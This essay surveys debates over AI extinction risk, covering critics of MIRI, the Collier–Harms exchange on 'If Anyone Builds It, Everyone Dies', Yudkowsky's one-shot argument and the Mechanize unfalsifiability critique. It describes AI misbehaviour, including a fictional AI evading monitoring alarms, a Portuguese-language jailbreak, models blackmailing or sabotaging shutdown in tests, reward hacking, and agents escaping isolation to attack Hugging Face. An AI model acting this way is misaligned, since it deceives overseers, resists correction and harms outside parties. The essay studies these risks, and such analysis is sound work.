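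The ethicists' usual charge is that talk of extinction takes attention and money from existing harms. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his sympathies are with the safety side, treats this as an empirical question, since attention to one field might reduce concern for the other or increase concern for both. He cites two preliminary studies from 2023. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in the months after two open letters had put extinction in the news. The other, an experiment, found that people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on problems in AI ethics. The first study can't separate the effect of the letters from that of the excitement over ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Häggström doesn't call either study conclusive. But they are better evidence than the confident statements on the other side, for which he found no comparable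 data.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most hostile version of the critique. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements as TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings with technology, extropians were an early and very optimistic group of transhumanists, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres traced connections between these movements and eugenics, racism and Christian ideas about the end of the world. The science writer Adam Becker attacked many of the same people in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*.

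Häggström reports Torres's view that, because of this shared ancestry, safety researchers who want to slow AI down are the same sort of people as the accelerationists who want to speed it up. On this view, the safety researchers will join the race to superintelligence once they think alignment is solved, and Torres regards that race as a Western and colonial project in any case. Häggström used to find this absurd, but now grants that some facts fit it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement about the risk of extinction and went on racing.

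History is relevant evidence here because the claim is about what people will do. Torres also describes MIRI's hopes more or less correctly, since MIRI asks for a delay, not a permanent ban. A voter who opposes superintelligence on any terms has reason to be wary of MIRI as an ally. But none of this is evidence about whether a trained network will adopt the goals its developers intend.

Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton unfairly. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said he thought digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Gebru and Torres left out the end of his sentence, where he said that both are happening now and that people need to confront them urgently.

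Häggström then does something similar to what he objects to. Since ethicists rarely explain why the arguments for extinction risk fail, he looks for psychological reasons for their dismissal. He suggests that years of opening lectures with Terminator jokes may have convinced them that the subject is silly, or that people who see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to take in a danger that would kill everyone equally. He labels this as speculation. C. S. Lewis coined the term Bulverism for explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are wrong. Häggström at least defends the premises first, though readers who reject that defence will find the psychology no more persuasive than Torres's genealogy.

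### Whose interests count against them

In October 2026 the British magazine Prospect published an essay prompted by Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger had put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. The essay argues that the proper response is to address "the framing", not the probabilities. It says the industry has taught the public to see its products as the work of geniuses, and that people who warn of doom advertise the products' power as effectively as those who promise paradise. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in the essay, complains that journalists listen to insiders with awe and treat everyone else as sceptics. She wants many kinds of expertise to counter the companies' power.

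Bender has a good point about whom to consult, since an engineer who builds language models has no special knowledge of labour law, or even of how likely extinction is. But criticising how the industry frames the danger doesn't establish how probable it is. If Hubinger is roughly right, the danger is enormous however the industry has presented it, and if he is wrong by a factor of a million, someone needs to show why. Prospect does make some claims of that kind, for example that "general intelligence" is an arbitrary bundle of skills and that AI's real successes are specialised systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the general language models that now do much of the programming at AI companies.

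The origin of a belief matters most to people who have to take someone's word for it. Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and then the head of an AI company announces that the danger is real. If he would have said so whether or not it was true, because it makes his product sound powerful, the announcement is no evidence and the estimate should stay at 5%. His motive is no reason to lower the estimate, because it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. If he is twice as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false, the estimate should rise to about 9.5%.

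AI companies also have a commercial reason not to warn of extinction, because such warnings frighten customers and invite regulation. Commercial interest may help explain why the case spread, but not where it came from, since Yudkowsky was making it before there was an AI industry to advertise. Coxon gave up his job before he spoke, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely, so salesmanship is an unlikely explanation for either. Commercial interest is also a reason to be careful when a company says it has the danger under control.

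MIRI depends on donors who accept its case, as Cegłowski noted, but sceptics have interests as well. LeCun worked for Facebook when he told the public not to fear AI, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who campaigns against regulating it, invests in technology companies. Researchers in AI ethics say they are competing with AI safety for attention and money. A reader who discounts all of these people's assurances still has to decide whether LeCun's safeguards would work.

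A belief's origins count against it more when they show that people would have believed it whatever the facts. Cegłowski's "Religion 2.0" is an argument of this type. Believers in superintelligence get a god, a judgement day and four routes to eternal life, so their belief may come from the same needs as religion. This plausibly explains some early enthusiasm for superintelligence. It fits MIRI's later history less well, because people who wanted comfort would be unlikely to conclude that superintelligence will probably kill them. Steven Pinker's 2026 complaints about the habits of rationalists are a similar kind of argument.

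A group's past predictions are a better guide than its motives, and they changed Matthews's mind. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) wrote in April that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong in 2015. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he had distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. Yet people he met that weekend went on to help found Anthropic and shape the character of its Claude models. He also cited recent forecasts, such as a 2024 prediction that AI investment would reach $520 billion in 2026. The actual total was heading for $650 to $700 billion.

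Matthews discloses that he now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. That is a reason to give his word less weight, but anyone can check the forecasts. They are evidence that AI would become powerful and important quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether it will turn against people, and an investment total is no evidence about that at all. He also acknowledges a counterexample, the Extropians (the first E in TESCREAL), whose predictions often went badly wrong. He says he now trusts the people who made the forecasts much more than he did, but they disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so trusting them as a group doesn't tell him which of them to believe.

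## Clara Collier's review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and MIRI's answer, 2025

Unlike Cegłowski and Matthews, Clara Collier writes about MIRI from inside the community around LessWrong, whose members call themselves rationalists. She edits the magazine Asterisk and worries about superintelligence too. In September 2025 she reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares put MIRI's case to the general public. She thought the book less coherent than the blog posts Yudkowsky had written almost twenty years earlier, and advised newcomers to read those instead.

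### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares put great weight on how companies make AI. In the book's phrase, engineers grow an AI by training it, and nobody designs the thinking that results. They argue that training an AI to do many kinds of task well also gives it goals as a side effect, and these may not be the goals its developers intended. One example is Mink, a chatbot whose makers reward it for keeping users engaged. Mink might come to prefer artificial partners to human ones, or meaningless text that triggers its sense of a good chat more strongly than any real chat does. While it is weak, it would behave well because that keeps its makers happy.

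Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would turn against people because of instrumental convergence, so its developers have one chance to give it the right ones. They conclude that even careful, well-meaning developers will fail with anything like present methods.

The middle of the book is a story about how this might happen. A company called Galvanic lets its new AI, Sable, think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers, not English, and Galvanic relies on alarms that go off when Sable thinks about forbidden things. During the night, Sable develops new concepts that the alarms don't recognise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to an alarm for thoughts about gods throwing lightning, which might work in English and Spanish but would miss a speaker who thought about electricity and air pressure. As a real precedent, they cite chatbots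 that companies had trained in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the training.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a worldwide halt, under which nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight chips would cost about $240,000, at about $30,000 each, whereas the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips.

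### Whether AI has to jump

The book contains the sentence "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." In *More Was Possible*, Collier agreed that a hard technical problem is almost impossible to solve when nobody can learn from mistakes. But she thought the sentence relied on the unstated assumption that present AIs differ so much from a superintelligence that studying them can't teach us anything. She found this plausible if AI went suddenly from below human ability to far above it, but thought people would get more than one shot if AI improved steadily, even quite fast.

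Collier expected Yudkowsky and Soares to defend the idea of a sudden jump, but found only two sentences about it in their introduction. She also thought the evidence so far was against such a jump. Companies have predicted fairly well how much their systems improve with more computing power. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years between the two.

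Collier also objected to how the book uses present-day AI. In 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and concluded that it would end up with alien values. He now reaches the same conclusion about networks that nobody writes by hand. Collier asked why the book spends a chapter on the method if it makes no difference. She added that training on human writing might make an AI's motives more human. The book's example of strangeness is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier didn't find jealousy especially alien, and such open hostility had become very rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users.

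Two methods can fail for different reasons, so reaching the same conclusion about both isn't a fault in itself. But it does raise the question of what observation would have changed that conclusion, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this its main criticism. Sydney is weak evidence for either side. Collier agreed that techniques that tamed a small chatbot in 2023 might not work on more capable and autonomous systems.

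### An asteroid and a second chance

The fullest answer was *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) by Max Harms, a novelist and alignment researcher at MIRI. He wrote in a personal capacity, and said in a footnote that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Harms replied to the review's original wording, where Collier said that everything in the book depended on an intelligence explosion. She has since changed this to "fast takeoff".

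Harms denied that the book's argument needs an intelligence explosion. In the book, Sable doesn't improve itself much until it already controls the planet, and he said that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way on purpose. The argument doesn't need a single dominant AI either, since they say they could have told a story about thousands of AIs waiting for the right day to act. Harms also objected to treating steady progress as slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, extends present trends and still arrives at an intelligence explosion.

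Even people who expect a gradual takeoff have become less sure of it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for defending that view, now gives it only a 40% chance, according to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. He defines a takeoff as slow if world economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The report is second-hand, but Christiano's forecasts are the ones gradualists cite most often.

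Harms mainly argued that people can learn from weaker AIs and still have only one "shot" at getting the first superintelligence right. He imagined astronomers discovering a killer asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, which helps, but they still get only one attempt because a failure would kill everyone. Similarly, if a weak AI tries to take over and fails, its makers learn something, but they have still never dealt with an AI that could succeed.

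This corrects a mistake in the review. How much people know beforehand is a separate question from whether they can try again afterwards, and steady progress mainly affects the first. Harms said his imagined Yudkowsky would call present alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant.

The two pictures look like this.

- Collier: weak AI → harmless failure → repair → stronger AI → smaller failure → repair → superintelligence that mostly works.
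- Harms: weak AI → harmless failure → repair → stronger AI → harmless failure → repair → first AI able to win → no more repairs if it fails.

They differ only in the last step, and Collier can accept Harms's last step if the earlier repairs carry over to it. That requires three things. The dangerous tendency has to appear in AIs too weak to act on it, or nobody will look for a repair. The repair has to keep working when the next AI is smarter and perhaps thinks differently. And an AI's good behaviour must not depend on its knowing that it would lose a fight, because one day that will stop being true. Harms considered the possibility that the first AI able to take over the world might also be the first to scheme seriously, since weaker AIs have no use for such plans. He thought it hard to say whether this would happen.

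Gradualists need all of these things to hold well enough, and a single bad failure could be fatal. This is a strong argument that the danger is serious. But to show that everyone will die, MIRI has to show that at least one of these things is bound to fail and that no other safeguard will catch the failure.

### What each side gave up

Collier answered in the comments. She withdrew the phrase about an intelligence explosion, saying she had chosen the most extreme wording from several drafts. She still held that the book's argument depends on a radical break between the dangerous AI and the ones before it. She argued that gradual progress gives people a fair chance, without claiming that it makes them safe. She would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high, but Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that no current plan can work.

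She also questioned Harms's description of what people must not build, a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Including that capability in the definition doesn't show that every misaligned superintelligence would have it. Whether an AI wins depends on its opponents and their defences as well as its intelligence. MIRI's stories often rely on engineered biology, but biologists told Collier that such projects would take many rounds of slow physical experiments, and she thought an AI might lack the data to skip them by simulation. If so, there could be a long period when AIs surpass human experts but still can't defeat humanity, and people's choices during it would matter a great deal.

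Much of the discussion after that was about Sable. Collier said that it wakes up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape. A reader pointed out that Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had made it reason in numbers, and that AIs in the book had already thought in 2024 about avoiding retraining. Collier had got some details wrong, but another reader noticed that her objection still held, because Sable's concepts do change in a single night, and the change both makes it more capable and keeps the alarms from going off. In a more continuous story, the two might not have happened at once.

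I think Collier's next point was her best. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the company's safeguards as shallow "clever tricks" and the AI's abilities as deep. Anyone who accepts those adjectives will expect the safeguards to fail, but the adjectives are not evidence. She asked what a deep safeguard would be and how anyone could recognise one. The Portuguese example is some evidence, because it is a real case of training failing to generalise. Her critic argued that safeguards had repeatedly failed in surprising ways because the problem was hard. Collier replied that developers had mostly been able to fix such failures when they tried, and that others came from commercial incentives. When someone mentioned AIs that cheat on their tasks to get a better score, she said this happened because companies had not made preventing it a priority. That is less comforting than it sounds, because companies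 that neglect a small fault may also neglect a large one.

Harms ended by agreeing that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. He thought it might be easy to predict that a godlike machine with the wrong goals would crush us, but not how good alignment research will be when somebody builds one. He also rejected the easy defence that the book is only about today's techniques, and Collier agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing about future techniques as well. Unlike most exchanges about MIRI, this one ended with each side having dropped an overstatement and both knowing that they disagreed about how easily an AI could take over the world.

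### Yudkowsky on irretrievability

In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the idea of a single attempt, which he thought AI companies and many safety researchers kept misunderstanding. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses examples from engineering and war. NASA's engineers knew they couldn't repair the Viking 1 lander in person once it was on Mars, so they built it to receive new software from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to look after its battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The engineers could no longer send a correction, because the lander needed the antenna to receive one, and nobody ever regained contact.

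NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, in the early 1990s, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapour had probably leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had flown earlier missions, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months in space. Yudkowsky's last example is the Maginot Line, the forts France built from 1929 using the lessons of the First World War. In 1940 Germany came through the Ardennes forest faster than French planners thought possible. The invasion was continuous, but France had no time to learn from the first battalions and rebuild its defences before the rest arrived.

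He then applied this to AI, arguing that any experiment people are sure to survive involves an AI that can't kill them, and that an AI that reasons well will know it can't. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't reveal whether to trust them with a billion, because a patient thief would return the ten dollars too. This is a better argument than the one about space probes because it gives a reason why tests might mislead. Unlike a valve on a probe, an AI could behave well during tests in order to gain trust.

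Yudkowsky denied saying that people can learn nothing from weaker AIs or must work everything out from pure theory. He accused his opponents of going to great lengths to mishear him. Commenters on the essay checked what the opponents had written. In 2022 Christiano had complained that Yudkowsky often slid from "you have to get alignment right on the first critical try" to the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier failures. One commenter compared this and three similar passages with the 2022 Yudkowsky essay that had prompted most of them. He judged that Christiano had exaggerated mildly and that the others had not misrepresented Yudkowsky at all. Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore mostly unfair to these critics, although his new essay makes clear what he means.

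The best answer came from one of them, the alignment researcher Sam Marks. He accepts that at each level of ability there is some chance of a catastrophe nobody can recover from. But he thinks this chance depends heavily on how much people have already done to study less capable AIs, strengthen the world's defences with them and get them to do alignment research. How much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. Marks and Yudkowsky disagree about a quantity, and Marks said the essay hadn't changed his estimate of it.

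Yudkowsky argues that going from safe experiments to a real superintelligence is a far bigger change than going from NASA's test chambers to space, and says that the opposite view might sound stupid even to the person stating it. He is probably right that the change is bigger, but we can't infer from this how much preparation would help. Another reader observed that war also gives each side only one attempt, and that Germany succeeded in 1940. Having only one attempt makes failure worse, but the chance of failure depends on how hard the task is.

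Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that developers would have roughly a two-thirds chance of success if they had to get things right only once and their only handicap was ordinary optimism. But he expects several critical attempts, because AIs will build their successors and each generation might betray the people relying on it. With two independent attempts at those odds, the chance of succeeding at both is 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%. The same calculation can also support Marks's case. If work on weaker AIs cut the chance of failure at each attempt from 1 in 3 to 1 in 30, the chance of succeeding at both would be about 93%.

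Kokotajlo doesn't expect nearly that much improvement. He puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90% if companies go on racing one another, partly because nobody understands AI as well as engineers understood rockets. He also described two ways to make a first critical try less dangerous. Developers could test an AI in conditions so realistic that it can't tell them from real use, so that real use is no longer the first try. They could also add monitoring and other safeguards that let them survive a failure, which would make the try no longer critical. He put much of his remaining hope in methods for reading an AI's internal reasoning. Someone replied that a company that caught its AI scheming would carry on anyway for fear of its competitors.

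A large gap in the essay is the plan many optimists rely on, in which moderately superhuman AIs solve alignment for their successors. A reader complained that he could find little from MIRI about it. When another reader raised the similar case of a data centre full of AIs at the level of human geniuses, Yudkowsky allowed that it would count as a victory if they could stabilise the world and were wise enough to notice when they couldn't align the next system, but he doubted they would be that wise. The concession is still important because such AIs would be closer to the ones people can study now than the superintelligence in most of his examples is.

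### The arguments, the title and the policy

Readers of the book often disagreed about several questions while appearing to disagree about one. In *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, Kendiukhov (2025) separated three: whether the book's arguments are sound, whether its title is true, and whether governments should do what it recommends. He asked critics who reject the arguments to explain why that is a reason to reject the title's claim and the recommendations too.

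As Collier noted, Scott Alexander recommended the book to general readers although he was much less certain of its main premise. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%. He disliked the new technique that lets Sable think much better with more chips, because it turned a story about many AIs improving over years into one about a single AI that becomes dangerous at a particular moment. But he thought a treaty backed by force was reasonable for anyone who shared the book's assumptions. In a review quoted in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Peter Wildeford found the central claims overconfident and warned about the downsides of a halt, but still called the book "a much-needed missing piece".

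Kendiukhov himself thinks the title would be true even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong, because alignment requires people to solve many independent problems at once. If a book listed twenty fatal obstacles and nineteen were imaginary, the twentieth could still kill everyone. That is logically correct, but the title says that everyone dies, so the remaining obstacle would have to be practically impossible to overcome. If the authors had already misjudged nineteen obstacles, a reader would have good reason to doubt their judgement of the last.

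His argument about policy is stronger, since nobody needs to be 99% sure of a disaster before taking expensive precautions. But the probability affects which precautions are best. Suppose that a campaign for a worldwide halt has a one in ten chance of succeeding, and that a halt would remove the danger completely. If the risk is 98% and alignment research can't reduce it, the campaign lowers it by almost 10 percentage points and nothing else helps. If the risk is 20%, the campaign lowers it by 2 points, while research that halved the risk would lower it by 10. Collier cared so much about the difference between certain and possible doom because people have to compare remedies if doom is only possible.

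Collier wrote in her review that mainstream safety organisations think MIRI's proposed limits on chips would be impossible to carry out and would "tank the global economy". Harms answered that hardly anyone owns eight such chips, that people could keep using existing AI, and that missing out on future growth is not the same as becoming poorer. This is a fair reply to the claim that the economy would tank, but giving up large future gains is still a cost. Harms didn't see a halt as a substitute for alignment research, and wanted the world to invest much more in it while slowing AI down.

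## Three founders of Mechanize argue that the case for doom cannot be tested, 2025 to 2026

Collier thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had argued their case badly. Two months after her review, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complained in "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" that nobody could test the case. Barnett had argued in 2023 that GPT-4 made human values easier to specify. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. They begin the essay by noting that their critics say the company's work will destroy the world.

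### Parables in place of evidence

The three founders treated the book as the nearest thing to a standard statement of the case for doom and looked in it for evidence. They found almost no research on real systems in the chapter on why AI would turn out misaligned, which has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth and more than 1,400 words about Mink, the imaginary chatbot. They wanted a theory of training that also makes predictions about current AIs, and called a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They did not ask for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists.

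Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's present friendliness is weak evidence of what is going on inside it, because developers train it over and over until it claims to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues answered that the same reasoning would apply to a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. He might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

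This comparison leaves out the training. If the office had spent years firing everyone who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be weaker evidence of generosity. People also know from experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, and they have no such experience with trained networks. But the cookies would still be some evidence, and so is the mostly friendly behaviour of AIs in situations that never came up in training.

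The essay also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining results only after they arrive. S.K., a LessWrong writer, answered it almost line by line in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, but one of his footnotes contains an example that supports the accusation. It quotes Yudkowsky's forecast that companies had a decent chance of controlling chatbots that feed users' delusions, through patches that "push the weirdness further from view". No result could count against this forecast, because AI would be considered strange if the patches failed and secretly strange if they worked.

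### What natural selection controls

The book supports its theory of training mainly with an analogy to evolution. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, resembles natural selection in making many small changes that raise a measure of success. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many descendants, and it produced people who like ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals of a trained AI to be just as hard to predict, and call them "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

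Barnett and colleagues think evolution and gradient descent have little else in common. Selection can change only the genome, which has about 3 billion letters and would fit into 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and much of what they store comes from experience, which selection does not act on. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight in the network directly. Evolution is therefore more like training a learning procedure that then trains a network, and it should not be surprising when that network has unexpected quirks.

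They prefer to compare training with how a person learns. Someone who grows up where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too. "You do get what you train for," they conclude. The objection to the analogy predates their essay, as the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes an earlier critique by Steven Byrnes.

In January 2026, Vasco Grilo reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter there pointed out that developers choose a fairly simple scoring rule and a standard procedure for updating the weights, rather than the individual weights, and that both would easily fit into DNA. So the number of weights that training can reach is a poor measure of developers' control. This is correct, but developers also choose the data, which gives them far more influence than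 a scoring rule alone.

More data doesn't always help, however, because training can't correct a wrong goal that scores as well as the right one, as in Bensinger's example of the AI that wants digits of pi. If the true answer is always the one raters like, training on a million examples won't favor honesty over flattery. Developers need examples in which raters dislike the true answer, and they need to know which answer is true.

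S.K. instead attacked the comparison with people. Societies have condemned extramarital sex for centuries without getting rid of it. Lending at interest is an awkward example for the same reason. Upbringing shaped medieval merchants' stated moral views more reliably than their behavior, and those who accepted the Church's ban often disguised the interest as a currency exchange fee.

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "train for", which can mean what developers intend or what they reward. S.K. blames GPT-4o's flattery on rewards that favoured pleasing the user, although OpenAI's written rules for its models forbade flattery. He also cites tests from August 2025 in which Kimi K2, whose developers had not trained it to flatter people, encouraged delusions least often. In both cases the behaviour followed the reward, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but GPT-4o's reward did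 not match the intention, which is what worries MIRI. The example of evolution adds little, because it shows only that an optimising process can produce minds with aims of their own, not that developers who choose the data and check the results will almost never get what they intended.

### Alien drives and human ones

The book's online appendix lists six kinds of evidence from real models, and Yudkowsky and Soares say these look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed. In a scenario Anthropic invented, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering, and chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide. Barnett and colleagues replied that Hitler was a person, that every other item is also a human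 vice, and that all of them are rare in AIs.

S.K. replied that GPT-4o had developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit, and that this was not a common human vice. He added that Grok's outburst reportedly followed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Few people would respond to that instruction by impersonating Hitler, and nobody had been trying to trick the model.

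Neither theory is easy to refute in this form. Almost any misbehaviour fits "human drives", since people have done nearly everything, and any behaviour the developers didn't want fits "alien drives". Both sides would need to say in advance which acts count as human.

A commenter on the repost thought the distinction was irrelevant, because a superintelligent person with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Another replied that this replaces the book's argument with a different one. That is true, but the new argument is better. It needs only an AI whose aims conflict with people's, so none of the six examples has to be alien to support it.

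### Who gains from being believed

Many of the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of Barnett and colleagues' essay were about money. One reader found it hard to trust arguments for building AI from people who sell automation. One of the three founders agreed that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did from his. But he said he had argued against pausing AI since at least 2023 and had not planned a company until shortly before Mechanize began. Barnett's earlier posts are consistent with this, although a founder's income can still affect how readily he changes his mind.

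Another commenter pointed out that MIRI depends on donors who fear AI, and said that it paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. Yudkowsky answered that he had received a separate gift, partly so that he could afford to change his mind in public. He also said he had changed MIRI's mission twice, first in 2001, when he decided that alignment might be a problem, and again in the early 2020s, when he decided that research would not solve it in time. These changes show that he was willing to surprise his donors, but both were towards greater alarm, so they are weaker evidence that he would announce good news.

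### Reasoning ahead of the evidence

The most important reply to the essay was that argument can establish some conclusions before anyone can test them. A commenter wrote that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. The commenter argued that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a smarter AI presumably will too, whether or not today's models can. The commenter called it silly to answer such an argument by saying there is no empirical evidence.

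The history of the ozone layer supports part of this. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any damage. They reasoned that the gases were too stable to break down near the ground and would drift upwards until ultraviolet light split off their chlorine. Each chlorine atom would then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Waiting for the hole before acting would have been a mistake, because the gases last for decades.

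However, scientists could test the steps of that argument separately. They had already found CFCs in the air far from any factory, they measured the reactions in laboratories, and within a few years they used balloons to detect the predicted chlorine compound at high altitude. Although the parts of the theory were well tested and it correctly predicted that ozone would decline, the early models badly underestimated the loss over Antarctica because they left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds.

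Some parts of MIRI's case, such as the orthogonality thesis, need no experiment. The claim that training will fail to instil the intended goals is more like the claim about chlorine, and researchers can test it on the networks they have. If MIRI answers that the claim holds only for systems nobody can build yet, the claim may still be true, but it is then an untested step in the argument and can't support near-certainty. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the point about testability and is wary of high probabilities of doom.

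Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They say that people will be able to notice and correct faults throughout the period when AIs can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over. Nobody can confirm that until the period is over.

### What each side had written beforehand

Neither side has published a list of forecasts for outsiders to score, but both left dated texts. The critics' texts include the Mechanize essay and Reason's review of the book, published before the events of July 2026 as *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. An event is evidence for one account over another only if it was more likely under that account. If an event had a 90% chance under one account and a 60% chance under the other, a reader who began with even odds should move only to 60–40 toward the first when it happens.

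| What happened | What MIRI's side had written | What others had written | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models cheat on coding tasks (2025) | Machines may follow the letter of a badly chosen objective (MIRI, 2015) | Engineers had reported the same fault by 1998 | Neither |
| Models use blackmail to avoid a shutdown in staged tests (2025) | Most goals give a reason to stay on (Omohundro, 2008) | AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve (LeCun and Zador, 2019) | MIRI over LeCun and Zador |
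| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July 2026) | AIs will pursue aims that only partly match their makers' (the book, 2025) | Language models cannot act in the world (Reason); the plausible risks resemble reward hacking (Barnett and colleagues) | Counts against Reason; otherwise neither |
| OpenAI learns of the attack from its victim | A company's alarms may miss what matters (the book, 2025) | People will observe problems and correct course (Barnett and colleagues) | MIRI |
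| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | A company that caught its AI scheming would carry on (a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, May 2026) | People will observe problems and correct course (Barnett and colleagues) | Mostly the critics |

One commenter on the Mechanize essay denied that MIRI deserved any credit for predicting reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Any account that includes ordinary machine learning would have predicted some cheating by language models.

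The blackmail results are harder to interpret. Anthropic had Claude handle email for a fictional company, where Claude found evidence of an affair and of plans to shut Claude down. In a passage Willison quoted in 2025, Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4, which Belshaw quoted in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, Anthropic saw no major new risk because the model had no coherent bad tendencies, generally preferred safe behaviour, and was poor at pursuing bad aims by itself. The last reason was bound to weaken as models improved.

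Staged tests can also mislead. Palisade Research reported that models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and cited Omohundro's 2008 paper as having predicted this. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated and found that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. A model trained on thousands of stories about characters fighting for their lives might also resist shutdown because it imitates them. An experiment could distinguish this from Omohundro's explanation by varying whether shutdown would stop the model from finishing its task. On his account, the model should resist only when shutdown would interfere with the task, whereas a model imitating human fear of death should resist either way.

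### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. A large group of them coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and into some of OpenAI's own systems. In an August report, METR estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The journalist Jesse Singal notes in *Will AI Kill You?* that OpenAI sharply limited what METR could examine, so the report is not a full account.

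This was closer to reward hacking than to a plan for taking over the world, and Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks. But they had also called such behaviour rare, and here more than half of the agents took part. The agents presumably ran on the same or closely related models and faced the same situation, so their behaviour is closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones. It is still a serious counterexample to the idea that misbehaviour is limited to occasional odd conversations.

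Reason's claim was the least accurate. Its review argued that language models have "no ability to act in the world" and that the parts of an agent that set goals, plan and carry out actions use traditional techniques that people can interpret. But in July, a trained network evidently did enough of the planning to surprise its developers.

METR also found agents telling others to sacrifice themselves for the group. In Omohundro's argument, an agent protects itself as a means to its goal, so it has less reason to do so when other agents can complete that goal. The finding fits his account better than the idea that models have picked up a human fear of death, though it is a detail from one incident.

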